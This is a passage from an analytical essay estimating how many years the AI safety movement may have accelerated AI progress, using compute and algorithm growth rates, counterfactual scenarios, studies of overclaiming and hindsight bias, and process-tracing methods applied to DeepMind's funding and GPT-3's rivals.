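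With illustrative values of *s* = 0.4, *h* = 0.15, *a* = 0.5, *f* = 0.5 and a delay of ten years, the field falls 10 × (0.4 + 0.25) = 6.5 powers of ten behind. It advances 1.05 powers of ten a year, so the speed-up is 6.5 / 1.05 ≈ 6.2 years. The late starter makes up nearly four of the ten years without ever moving faster than we did, because chips and algorithms improved during the delay.

That is still more than the commenter's 48 months. To cut the delay to four years, the late starter has to increase its spending faster. Suppose the milestone takes 15 years in the actual history, which comes to 15 × 1.05 = 15.75 powers of ten. By year ten the late starter has only 10 × (0.15 + 0.25) = 4, so it must gain the other 11.75 by year 19, or 1.31 a year. Chips and algorithms supply 0.65 of that. Spending has to supply the other 0.66, so it must grow about 4.5-fold a year for nine years instead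 of 2.5-fold.

A developer that started late would end up with nearly the same budget as the real developers. Four more years of falling chip prices would save it some money, but it would spend almost all of that making up for the algorithms that nobody invented during the delay. It would have to fit fifteen years of spending growth into nine.

### With measured growth rates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing used to train the leading language models grows fivefold a year, or 0.7 powers of ten. Elsewhere Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold a year since 2020. Dividing the fivefold growth by the 1.3-fold gain from cheaper chips leaves about 3.8-fold for everything else, mostly higher spending but also longer training runs. So *h* is about 0.11 and *s* about 0.59.

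Estimates for algorithms vary more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of twofold to sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three well-known estimates. Epoch AI found that the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, Amodei guessed fourfold a year, and a study of prices estimated about threefold. All three are close to threefold a year, which makes *a* about 0.48.

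| Growth in training computing | Gain from algorithms | Share of algorithmic progress that continues | Speed-up from a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 50% | 7.0 years |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 50% | 6.7 years |
| 6-fold | 3-fold | 50% | 7.2 years |
| 5-fold | 2-fold | 50% | 7.4 years |
| 5-fold | 6-fold | 50% | 6.6 years |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | all | 5.0 years |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | none | 9.0 years |

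The disagreement about growth rates changes the answer by only less than a year. The share of algorithmic progress that would have continued changes it by four years, and nobody has measured that share. Even if all of it had continued, a ten-year delay would have left AI five years behind at these rates, unless the late starter then progressed faster than the real field did.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) is the best evidence on that share. It estimates that the gain from big improvements, such as the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, grows with the amount of computing. Developers who kept increasing their computing got gains of tens of thousands of times, while smaller developers' gains were much closer to the improvement in hardware. If, without growing budgets, algorithms had improved only as fast as chips, about a quarter of normal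 progress would have continued, and the speed-up from a ten-year delay would be 8.1 years.

But a gain that depends on scale can still be had later. If researchers had published the transformer and nobody had built a large one, the first company to build one would still have gained its advantage. That company would have had both better algorithms and more computing for the same money. This makes the catch-up argument considerably stronger, provided that somebody would still have had the idea. For the transformer this is quite likely, since Google's researchers invented it for translation.

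These rates also make it hard to imagine that nobody would have tried 2023's kind of AI within a decade. GPT-4 cost roughly $100 million to train. After ten years of cheaper chips and no other progress, the same training would cost about $7 million. If algorithms had also improved as fast as chips, it would cost around half a million, and if they had improved at half their actual rate, about $30,000. Many companies could afford any of these sums, and a keen amateur could afford the last.

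### Could a late starter spend that much faster?

At the measured rates, spending would have to grow about 9.5-fold a year for nine years to bring the seven years down to four. This calculation assumes one steady growth rate, which makes the reduction look hopeless, but a budget is much easier to raise when it is small.

The image-recognition network of 2012 trained for less than a week on two gaming cards, which together cost about $1,000. Suppose a late starter was still working at that scale after ten years, then raised its budget once by a factor of about 3,400 and grew it at the normal rate afterwards. The speed-up would fall from seven years to four. The new budget would be $3.4 million, close to outside estimates of what GPT-3's computing cost. Google could have paid that at any time, but it needed somebody inside the company to believe in the project. With the illustrative values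 from the previous calculation, a 200-fold increase, to $200,000, would be enough for the same reduction.

The same jump is impossible later, because multiplying a $100 million training run by 3,400 gives $340 billion. So a late starter could probably make up a delay from the years when training runs were cheap quite quickly, but would have much more trouble making up one that began in 2023. This counts against large estimates for DeepMind in particular, because most of its head start falls in the years when catching up was cheapest.

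The small budgets of the early years are also a reason not to apply the current rates to the whole history. A budget growing 3.8-fold a year would multiply by about 600 million in 15 years, from $1,000 in 2012 to $600 billion. At the illustrative rate of 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about $1 billion, which is far more believable. So for a delay starting in 2012, 6.2 years is probably a better estimate than seven years.

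The supply of chips also limits how fast a late starter could catch up. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, and its *Data Insights* reports 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity over the latest year. Training runs grow faster than that, so the largest run's share of the supply roughly doubles every year. A late starter that raised spending 9.5-fold a year would use about 12 times as much computing each year, so its share would have to grow about fivefold a year. Starting from 1% of the world's supply, it would need the entire supply in less than three years.

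The supply of chips would also be smaller without the AI boom. Chipmakers designed their recent products for AI and built factories for them because AI companies were buying. The commenter concedes part of this by describing a graphics card with fewer AI circuits. If chips had improved at half the actual rate during the ten years, the speed-up would rise by about half a year, to 7.5 years. The missing factories matter more, since they take years to build, and a company that suddenly wants a million chips can't buy them from a supplier that has made only graphics cards for games.

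Catching up is easier in the real industry than it would be if everybody started late, because latecomers now have others to copy. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the performance of the leading models reaches consumer hardware within a year. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and only two years later it released Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as having the largest known training run. But xAI knew what to build because others had already built it, and it could hire people who had done the work before.

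Anthropic is a similar case. Someone on LessWrong argued that its staff take superintelligence more seriously than their rivals do, and that this helped the company catch up with DeepMind and OpenAI from very far behind. If so, Anthropic is evidence that a late starter can close a gap of several years. But that attitude came from the safety movement, so the case is little help in estimating how fast people who had never heard of the movement would have gone.

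The formula leaves out another advantage of starting late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Much of that growth came from collecting text that was already on the internet. People would have written that text anyway, so a company that started ten years late could have collected it all at once.

### A world without a safety movement

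An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum presents the catch-up argument as a story. In the story, Yudkowsky never talked to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, Hinton and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell never worried about AI, and nobody outside science fiction took AGI seriously. As a result, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. This scenario removes more than the safety movement. Hinton became worried late in his career, and his work on neural networks didn't depend on that worry.

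Neural networks still learn to recognise images in 2012, but companies buy chips for them years later than in our world. Google Brain, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories do most of the research. They invent the transformer for translation, and cloud companies quietly offer crude language models as one more service. No one tries to make the models much bigger until hobbyists train larger ones on stolen data and the big firms copy them. Few firms collect people's ratings of answers, because it costs money and customers can add a list of forbidden words instead.

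In the essay's scenario, the public first notices language models in 2025. By the beginning of 2027, companies are putting billions of dollars into models at what the essay calls GPT-6 level, and people end up losing control to AI at about the same time as in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress. The movement's speed-up is several years at the level of GPT-3.5, but almost none of it passes through, in the first section's sense, to the end of the scenario.

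The author says plainly that none of this is evidence. The story is meant to challenge an assumption that critics of the movement often make without noticing, that the world without Yudkowsky would have had more time, and it does this well. A critic who says that AGI would have come ten years later also needs a story that explains why nobody would have tried scaling in those years.

Some of the story's numbers are plausible. In it, companies train models as big as GPT-4 for several million dollars by about 2026. Four years of cheaper chips would cut a $100 million training cost to only about $35 million, but with half the normal progress in algorithms as well, a model of the same ability would cost about $4 million.

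The final sprint is much harder to believe. By a common rule of thumb, each whole step in the GPT series takes about 100 times as much computing as the one before, so going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6 takes about 100,000 times as much. At fivefold growth a year, that would take about seven years. The essay gives no date for the GPT-3.5 stage, but even if it came at the start of 2024, the computing used in training runs would have had to grow 46-fold a year to reach GPT-6 on time.

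The story makes this possible with an invented event. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In the story, trouble during the pandemic and pressure from European regulators lead it to license its technology to Nvidia, Intel and others, so chip production can grow very quickly once demand appears. Without a safety movement, people might have paid ASML less attention, but that is a weak reason to expect it to give up its monopoly. If ASML had kept its technology to itself, the companies in the story would have been ready to spend the money in 2027 but unable to buy enough chips, and the gap would have closed more slowly.

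### Ideas that have to come in order

Extra spending can't speed up every part of the work. For a ten-year delay to mean a speed-up of less than four years, the late starter would have to do in under nine years what took the real field fifteen. If twelve of those fifteen years went on steps that each had to wait for the one before, the late starter would finish at least 22 years after the real field began, and the speed-up would be at least seven years however much it spent.

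The commenter recognized this, writing that the other world could take as long as ours from its starting point only if a surprisingly large part of our progress had come from insights that depend on one another. Their impression was that it hadn't. That is reasonable, because researchers have often found more than one way to do a job, as the substitutes for RLHF show, and xAI's two years suggest that the engineering can go very fast when people know what they are aiming at.

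But some of the waiting is hard to avoid even with unlimited money. Engineers learn how to run 10,000 chips together partly by first running 1,000. Nobody could have studied how people abuse capable chatbots before those chatbots existed. About three and a half years passed between the release of GPT-2 and the end of GPT-4's training, at a company that was already moving fast. A late starter might have made the same progress in two years, but hardly in six months.

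### How long would everyone else have waited?

The speed-up is proportional to how much later others would have raised spending, so the length of this delay matters more than anything else in the formula. At the measured rates, and without a sprint, each year of delay corresponds to a speed-up of about 0.7 years. A speed-up of 6 to 48 months therefore requires a delay of between nine months and a little under six years, and an average of five years requires about seven. A speed-up of more than ten years requires that nobody else would have raised spending for over 14 years, and one of 40 years requires a delay of 57 years.

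A complete halt of even seven years is hard to defend. Google developed Google Brain and the transformer itself, and nothing suggests that it would have frozen its AI budgets until the 2020s. More plausibly, the rest of the field would have kept increasing its spending each year, but with less conviction than people who believed they were building the most important technology in history.

The formula can account for this if part of the growth in spending also continues. If the rest of the field had kept up half the growth in spending and half the progress in algorithms for ten years, the speed-up would be 4.5 years. With half the growth in spending and three quarters of the progress in algorithms, it would be 3.5 years. With 80% of the growth in spending and 90% of the progress in algorithms, it would be 1.4 years.

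So the commenter's "under 48 months" may well be right, though perhaps for a different reason from the one they gave. It holds if other companies would have made somewhat more than half of the progress in the meantime, even if a late starter could not cover nine years of progress at several times the normal pace. Nobody in the thread said what share they thought those companies would have made. Two people who accept every published growth rate will still disagree by years if one thinks the share is half and the other 90%.

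## How far admissions and rough estimates can be trusted

The main reason to believe an admission is that people rarely volunteer what shames them. American courts usually exclude second-hand statements, but they allow some that would damage the speaker so badly that a reasonable person would make them only if he believed them. Irving's remark that safety work inside the labs speeds up AI comes closest to that standard. He had done such work for years, and the most he gained from the remark was a better explanation of why he had left.

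Insiders also saw the decisions being made. Irving knew why his team wanted bigger language models, and Altman knew his own reasons for starting OpenAI. Outsiders have to reconstruct such reasons from emails and other people's memories.

But insiders saw only what happened, and how much they sped up AI also depends on what other people would have done without them. Irving can explain what his team did in 2018, but he has no special knowledge of what rival companies would have built if the team had never existed. A Google manager with no ties to the movement who rejected a large language model as too expensive might be a better source on that than anyone who has made an admission. Such people rarely come up in the debate because nobody asks them for admissions.

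### Reasons to exaggerate

Unlike most confessions, an admission of having hastened AGI can make the speaker look more important, at least to people who expect AGI to be the most significant event in history. Someone who says that his circle brought AGI forward by years is accusing his friends of terrible harm, but he is also saying that they are among the most influential people alive. Some people would find that easier to live with than having had no effect. There is no sign that Habryka wrote his messages for this reason, but the possibility weakens the argument from shame.

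Another problem is that people who say "we sped up AI" often mean that others in the movement did. Habryka ran a forum and an office, while the companies he wished didn't exist belonged to people he had come to distrust. Ngo doesn't claim to have sped anything up himself, and he uses his history of the field to argue against strategies that others are following now. Christiano estimated that his own work sped AI up by a few days. The movement has argued for years about whether to work with AI companies, and claims of a large speed-up help one side of that argument. They can still be true, since people often choose a side because of what they believe happened. But the courts' reasoning doesn't apply to an admission that mainly hurts the speaker's opponents.

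Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky cost him almost nothing either, and it suited OpenAI.

### Reasons to play it down

People who work at AI companies have good reasons to keep their estimates low. They hold shares, their friends work there, and few employers would welcome a claim that their company makes the world less safe. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. Ngo downvoted a post that might have annoyed OpenAI even though nobody had threatened him. Researchers elsewhere often depend on funders who once supported the same companies.

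A company wants investors to believe that rivals can't easily copy its research. If it was founded for the sake of safety, it also wants the public to believe that rivals would have done much the same without it. These two claims about its replaceability are hard to reconcile.

Lawsuits make people careful about what they write down. Musk's case against OpenAI turned private emails into exhibits, and anyone who now writes that his work hastened a dangerous technology has to expect that it may be used in court. A drop in admissions over the next few years would therefore be poor evidence that insiders have less to admit.

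The estimates match the speakers' positions fairly well. Christiano, whose technique was under attack, estimated a speed-up of days or weeks. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, thought in 2023 that one more competitor would make much less difference than before. Habryka, a critic of the companies, estimated months. This pattern may reflect bias, but it would also appear if everyone were sincere, because people who believe a company does harm are less likely to join it or stay.

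### Remembering one's own part

People with no motive to mislead can still overrate their part in joint work. In a 1979 study, the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked 37 married couples how much each spouse contributed to household activities such as shopping and child care. *Who's Really Doing the Work?* (Schroeder, 2017) gives the average total of the two spouses' claims as 103%. The excess is small, but the couples also overclaimed things nobody is proud of, such as starting arguments and messing up the house, which vanity can't explain. People were present for everything they did themselves but only some of what their partners did, so their own actions come to mind more easily. An admission of having caused harm can therefore be exaggerated for the same reason as a claim of credit.

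In *Many hands make overlooked work*, Schroeder, Caruso and Epley expected overclaiming to grow with the size of the group, since each member has more colleagues to overlook. In their best test, they randomly assigned 339 visitors at a Chicago museum to teams of three or six, and each visitor squeezed a handgrip as many times as possible in a minute. Although hardly anyone's self-respect depends on such a task, the shares claimed by members of three-person teams added up to 104% on average, and those in six-person teams to almost 114%. In the six-person teams, the claims of members who rated only themselves added up to nearly 123%, while members who first had to rate each teammate claimed less.

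Totals are higher for real work, where nobody measures each person's contribution. People who co-wrote psychology papers claimed 140% between them. When 1,962 people recalled groups they had belonged to, the members of large groups who rated only themselves claimed the equivalent of 236%. That figure is less reliable, because each person described a different group and may have chosen one in which they did a lot. Schroeder also describes an experiment in which two workers and a manager claimed about 120%, compared with 110% for three workers. So people on the edge of a project seem to add to the overclaiming, and the AI safety movement has many of them, including donors, bloggers and conference hosts.

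Overclaiming is probably common in this dispute, but it is too small to explain the disagreement. A total of 236% means the average member exaggerates by a factor of about 2.4. Estimates for the whole movement range from six months to more than ten years, a factor of over 20. Dividing the angry commenter's five years by 2.4 still leaves a little over two years. Dismissing the large estimates requires a better reason than egocentric memory, such as evidence that others would soon have done the same work.

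### How honest claims can add up to 200%

John Lennon claimed 70% of the Beatles song "Eleanor Rigby" and Paul McCartney claimed 80%. They were dividing up the same song and their shares add up to 150%, so at least one of them was wrong. But claims about what would have happened without somebody don't have to add up to 100%.

Suppose Ana starts an AI lab, Ben funds it, and Chloe introduced them. Without Ana, nobody would have opened such a lab for another 12 months. Without Ben, Ana would have needed 8 more months to find an investor. Without Chloe, Ana and Ben would have met 4 months later through someone else. If each of them truthfully reports their own effect, the claims add up to 12 + 8 + 4 = 24 months. But without any of the three, such a lab would have opened 12 months later, so together they have claimed twice the actual speed-up.

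The first four months of the delay count three times because they depend on all three people. The next four count twice because they depend on Ana and Ben, and the last four depend on Ana alone. We could divide each stretch equally among the people it depends on, which gives Ana 7.3 months, Ben 3.3 and Chloe 1.3. These add up to 12, apart from rounding, but none of them measures how much later the lab would have opened without that person.

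So if the founders, funders and friends of DeepMind together claim more than the whole speed-up, we can't tell from that total whether they are exaggerating or are all correct.

### Hindsight

Nearly all of these statements date from after ChatGPT, when everyone knew how things had turned out. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, first published in 1975), Fischhoff tested how such knowledge affects people's judgement. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an event they didn't know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred, but each group was given a different outcome, so the sentence was false for three of them.

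In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher average probability if they believed it had happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. Fischhoff then told new students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and the difference was still 9.2 points. He called the effect "creeping determinism".

The outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students who thought the British had won gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution after serious setbacks than students who thought the Gurkhas had won did.

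Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found a clear effect of 0.6 standard deviations. Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) didn't find one. Both also studied depressive symptoms, so they may be related projects, and their tests may have been too weak to detect an effect. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, considers the evidence for hindsight bias in general substantial. The bias is probably real, but its size isn't known well enough to justify correcting a remembered estimate by subtracting 10.8 points.

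Hindsight could bias estimates of the speed-up in either direction. If ChatGPT now looks inevitable, everyone who helped to build it looks replaceable, and the speed-up seems small. But hindsight also makes the events that led to ChatGPT look more important than they did at the time, which makes the speed-up seem large. For example, the party where DeepMind's founders met Thiel now seems like the start of a race, while people forget the parties where founders met investors who said no. No experiment shows which effect is stronger in this case.

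Hindsight has a clearer effect on guilt. If the result looks obvious afterwards, the people who didn't foresee it look foolish, even to themselves. Fischhoff writes that such a person adds "the insult of regret" to the injury. How guilty people felt in 2023 is therefore a poor guide to how many months they had sped AI up by.

Fischhoff also reports on a study in which people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had happened. Similarly, someone who says in 2023 that he saw the race coming in 2015 may honestly remember it that way, even if he was less sure at the time. Documents written before the outcome, such as Altman's 2015 email and Habryka's October 2022 list, avoid most of this problem.

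### Tests for a claim about what would have happened

Historians and political scientists have long argued about how to judge claims about what would have happened if history had gone differently. Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed six criteria that many later writers start from. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, examines all six and disputes several.

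A claim about what would have happened should make clear exactly what changes and what the change is supposed to affect. "OpenAI doesn't release ChatGPT" does this well. "Without Anthropic" does it less well, because it leaves out why Anthropic doesn't exist. Virmajoki shows why this matters by considering whether he would have eaten bread for breakfast if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen. If he hadn't been to the shop, there would probably have been no bread either, but if his children had eaten the oatmeal, the bread would still be there. Likewise, Anthropic might not exist because its founders stayed at OpenAI, which could have made OpenAI faster, or because investors had lost interest in AI, which would have slowed everyone down. Virmajoki recommends imagining the thing absent for a reason that has no separate effect on the outcome. That is hard for a company full of experienced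 researchers, because they would all have gone somewhere else and could have affected AI progress there.

A counterfactual should rewrite as little history as possible, as under the philosophers' rule in the first section. Having Hassabis miss the party at Thiel's house takes only a small change, since he could easily have missed it. A world in which nobody ever worries about AI needs many changes, and is close to what Levy calls a miracle counterfactual. Virmajoki doesn't think this makes questions about such a world illegitimate, but there may be nothing to compare it with, and estimates for the whole movement have the same problem.

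The reasoning from an imagined change to its result has to fit the known facts, and it mustn't make the change itself implausible. The standard example is the economist Robert Fogel's argument that the 19th-century American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways. He suggested that people would have invented the car engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that if invention responds to need so readily, it should have produced the railways too.

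A similar objection applies to the claim that, without the safety movement, big companies would have built ChatGPT at about the same time because the profits were so obvious. Google had invented the transformer and had its own chatbot, yet it let a much smaller company go first. Perhaps the profits became obvious only after OpenAI had shown them, but then OpenAI's part was larger than the claim allows. Virmajoki thinks that Elster asked too much, since we can simply stipulate that the railways never existed and leave the theory unchanged. Even so, anyone who holds that companies quickly seize any obvious profit has to explain why Google waited.

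A good claim also has implications that people can check. The commenter who thought Anthropic had brought AGI forward by three to five months expected that OpenAI would have to respond to Claude's new context window of about 100,000 tokens. OpenAI matched it with GPT-4 Turbo about six months later. That fits the idea that the two companies respond to each other, though a company under great pressure would probably have been quicker. One case can't settle the question because, as Virmajoki points out, a prediction can fail when a side assumption is wrong, and OpenAI may have had more urgent work.

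Levy adds that the best counterfactuals make fairly short-term predictions and allow for others who might return events to their original course, in this case the second investor and the rival lab. By his standard, a claim about the date of DeepMind's founding or about investment in 2023 is much safer than a claim about the date of AGI.

He also warns of "counterfactuals of convenience", which people construct to support what they already think. Someone who believes cheap chips drive AI will imagine others catching up quickly, while someone who believes it takes rare conviction will imagine a long wait. Tetlock and Belkin found it disturbing that every school of thought can produce its preferred histories. Virmajoki doesn't mind this and would rather map the histories each theory allows. For the speed-up, that would mean giving a separate range for each theory of what drives progress until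 someone can show which theory is right.

### The statements side by side

The table scores the main statements and figures from 0 to 2. Access is 2 for people who took part in the events and 0 for those with no known role. Stake is 2 if the speaker had little to gain, 0 if they had an obvious interest in the answer, and a question mark if their interests aren't known. Counterfactual is 2 if it is clear what changes and roughly what happens instead. Milestone is 2 if the speaker defines the milestone and 1 if they just say AGI or something similar. Working is 2 if a reader can redo the calculation and 1 if the speaker gives only reasons or part of the arithmetic. Independence is lower if the speaker relied on other people's stories or was reacting to their figures. The scores are judgements, and another reader could reasonably move many of them by a point.

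| Statement or figure | Access | Stake | Counterfactual | Milestone | Working | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: Yudkowsky did most to accelerate AGI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Irving: safety work in labs speeds up AI | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Ngo: safety researchers did much of the work on early chatbots | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Habryka: the community had a "quite large" effect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
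| Christiano: his own work, a few days | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Christiano: ChatGPT, 1 to 4 weeks | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Habryka: ChatGPT, 8 to 16 weeks | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Commenter: Anthropic, 3 to 5 months | 0 | ? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Karnofsky: AGI gains no more time than the product did | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Lightcone commenter: movement, under 48 months | 0 | ? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
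| Second Lightcone commenter: about 5 years | 0 | ? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Habryka: 3% chance of more than 10 years | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ngo's reader: at most 24 to 48 months | 0 | ? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table has no column for totals because strength in one column can't make up for a gap in another. Irving, for example, is the most believable witness in it, but he named no milestone and gave no figure, so we can't estimate a speedup in weeks from what he said.

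The two witnesses with the best access either didn't estimate the length of the speedup or said it was very short. Every estimate longer than half a year comes from someone who wasn't present at the events, or isn't known to have been. Insiders may play the effect down, or knowing the details may make it easier for them to think of someone else who would have done the same work.

Christiano's estimate for his own work is the only one with full marks for both access and working, and he also has the most to gain from a low answer. His arithmetic is easy to repeat, but the result depends on his starting figure of a few tenths of a percent, which was a guess. Showing the working makes an estimate easier to correct, but the estimate could still be wrong.

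### Several figures from one conversation

Five of the six figures for the whole movement come from the comments under the Lightcone post, and one person gave two of those five.

The people in that thread had read the same post and could read each other's answers. The first question contained two anchors, 6 to 48 months and more than a decade, which everyone who answered later could see. Readers of a post about regretting the movement's influence were also more likely than most people to think it had a lot of influence, and someone who estimated the speed-up at a week had little reason to reply.

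A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much a group of similar opinions is worth. If *n* people's errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, their average is as informative as the average of

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent people of the same quality. With five people and a correlation of 0.8, this comes to 5 / 4.2 ≈ 1.2. Even with a correlation of 0.5 it is only about 1.7. Nobody has measured the correlation among these commenters, but five figures from one thread are probably worth about as much as one or two from people who had never met.

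The reader of Ngo's history gave his estimate of 24 to 48 months three years later and in a different place, so it is more independent. But 48 months was already the upper end in the Lightcone thread, and he may have remembered it. He may also have chosen four years because it is a round number.

The agreement between Christiano and Habryka has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Both thought ChatGPT might have added 2 to 5% to investment in AI, but both used Habryka's figure for the total, so an error in that figure would throw off both estimates.

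The evidence that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find its first investor is better in this respect, because it doesn't all depend on one person's memory, and Legg had no obvious reason to give Yudkowsky credit. But it is only evidence that Yudkowsky made an introduction, and doesn't show how many months, if any, this sped up AI.

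## Methods that could measure the speed-up better

Most of the figures so far come from forum replies, and none comes from a study designed to measure the speed-up. Historians, economists and risk analysts have methods for questions like this, but each method suits only part of the chain of events from an investor's party to AGI. An estimate of the whole speed-up would have to combine several.

### Tracing one decision through documents

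Political scientists often explain a single decision by process tracing. They list the rival explanations, work out what evidence each would have left behind, and look for it. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts such evidence into four kinds and illustrates them with a Sherlock Holmes story.

A hoop test rejects a claim that doesn't fit the evidence, but fitting the evidence proves little. One man in the story remained a suspect because he carried a possible murder weapon, but anybody with a heavy stick would have passed the same test. A smoking gun is evidence that would be very unlikely unless the claim were true. Somebody drugged the stable boy's dinner, which a maid had brought from the trainer's house, so the plan must have begun there. Finding a smoking gun strongly supports a claim, but failing to find one doesn't refute it.

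Weaker evidence, which Collier calls a straw in the wind, changes the probability only slightly, and a single "doubly decisive" piece that settles everything is rare. How one grades evidence also depends on what one already believes. For example, the timidity of the man with the weapon clears him if one believes timid people never commit savage murders, but it is only a straw in the wind if one believes they occasionally do.

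The method can also produce numbers. One of Collier's teaching examples is Henry Brady's study of the 2000 American election. Television networks declared Al Gore the winner in Florida about ten minutes before polls closed in the state's western counties. The economist John Lott estimated from voting statistics that this reduced George W. Bush's vote by at least 10,000. Brady asked how many people could still have been on their way to vote, how many of them supported Bush, how many had heard the news, and how many would have turned back. He estimated that Bush lost between 28 and 56 votes.

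To study DeepMind's first outside investment in the same way, we need a precise claim, such as that the founders would have received it at least six months later without Yudkowsky's introduction to Thiel. The rival claim is that they would have got it sooner than that, from Thiel by another route or from someone else. TASO's *Process tracing*, a guide for evaluators, recommends specifying what we should observe if each hypothesis is true and if it is false. It's best to do this before reading the archive, because almost any email looks like support for a claim once we've read it.

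The claim has to pass at least two hoop tests. The first is that the founders had no comparable offer in August 2010. Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026), an investor's blog post, quotes Hassabis saying that finding the initial funding "was very hard", and adds that almost everyone he asked refused. The claim seems to pass this test, but the evidence comes only from memories and doesn't include the dates of the refusals.

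The second is that the founders had no other quick way to reach Thiel. The claim is weaker here. Business Insider, relaying *The New York Times*, reports that Hassabis had prepared for the meeting for a year and had planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess, which he knew Thiel loved. Thiel later invested about $2.25 million. After preparing for that long, Hassabis would probably have looked for another way to reach Thiel if the first had failed. But he might not have spent a year on Thiel if he had known many other investors worth asking. He might also have managed without a personal introduction but still needed the institute's conference, where the two met, according to a press summary on LittleSis.

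A smoking gun for the claim would be an email from the summer of 2010 in which a founder says they will return to university, or build a product first, if Thiel refuses. A smoking gun for the rival claim would be a term sheet from another investor dated that autumn. A note at Thiel's firm reading "Yudkowsky vouches for them" would show that the introduction worked, but not how long the founders would have waited without it.

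These records would probably settle the matter:

- the founders' emails from mid-2009 to early 2011, including the invitation to Thiel's party
- a dated list of the investors they approached, with the answers
- draft term sheets and Founders Fund's notes on the deal
- DeepMind's filings at the British company register, which show when it issued shares
- the founders' savings and budget, which limited how long they could go on asking

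A researcher can make this reasoning explicit with probabilities. Suppose the researcher starts out 50% confident in the claim and finds no second offer in the emails. If the emails would lack a second offer 95% of the time when the claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the claim's probability rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 61%. If an email about giving up would turn up 20% of the time when the claim is true and 2% of the time when it is false, finding one raises the probability to 94%, and not finding one lowers it to 56%. The researcher can repeat the calculation for delays of one month, one year and two years to get a probability distribution over delays.

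The main flaw is that investors who were never approached because Thiel had already invested left no written record. A researcher could interview the investors who refused and ask what would have changed their minds, but they now have good reason to claim that they nearly invested.

### How long rivals took

If the movement's people hadn't built GPT-3 or ChatGPT, other people would have had to. So a researcher can pick a technical milestone, list the teams that reached it next, remove those with strong ties to the movement, and count the months until the first remaining team reached it. That count estimates how much later the milestone would have been reached without the movement.

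Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* supplies most of the data for GPT-3. Ben Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project, mostly in 2022, and consulted around 30 experts. Rethink Priorities is close to effective altruism. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. Meta, which set out to replicate GPT-3, succeeded 23 months after its publication.

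Seven months is the wrong lag for this purpose, because Gopher was partly Irving's project. He told Cottier that his colleagues had already begun scaling up language models for use in alignment schemes, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Without DeepMind, the earliest models on Cottier's list date from about May 2021, which lengthens the lag to 12 months.

Even those other teams didn't work independently, since all of them could read about GPT-3. That made building a similar model cheaper and more attractive. Cottier estimates that Meta's final training run cost $1.7 million, against $12 million for OpenAI's two years before, and that Meta needed a core team of 11 where OpenAI had needed 25. Better chips explain part of the savings, and published methods and free software explain much of the rest. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power, but Cottier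 thinks they lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 would be so useful.

So the lag understates how long rivals would have taken alone, and the time they saved by knowing about GPT-3 has to be added back. Cottier, in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, guesses that GPT-3's existence sped up Google and DeepMind by six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18. If the same applied to the other teams, the first of them would have needed 18 months alone (the 12-month lag plus six), with a range of 13 to 30. This correction is as speculative as many of the estimates it is supposed to replace.

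Cottier also asked when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3, judging by what they knew just before it appeared. The average trend in training computing reached GPT-3's level in June 2022, 25 months late. But record-setting models are often about ten times above the average, and allowing for that cuts the gap to two months. A researcher who had trained large models at a safety lab thought GPT-3 had pushed other labs in this direction about a year early. Cottier gave these three figures weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

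$$0.3 \times 25 + 0.5 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 12 = 10.9 \text{ months}$$

His 90% range is 5 to 17 months. He admits it should be wider, because it treats the errors in the three figures as independent although two of them use the same data. Each figure has a margin of error of about ten months either way. Averaging independent errors shrinks the margin to about six months, but if all three figures were wrong in the same direction, it would stay at ten and the range would be 1 to 21 months.

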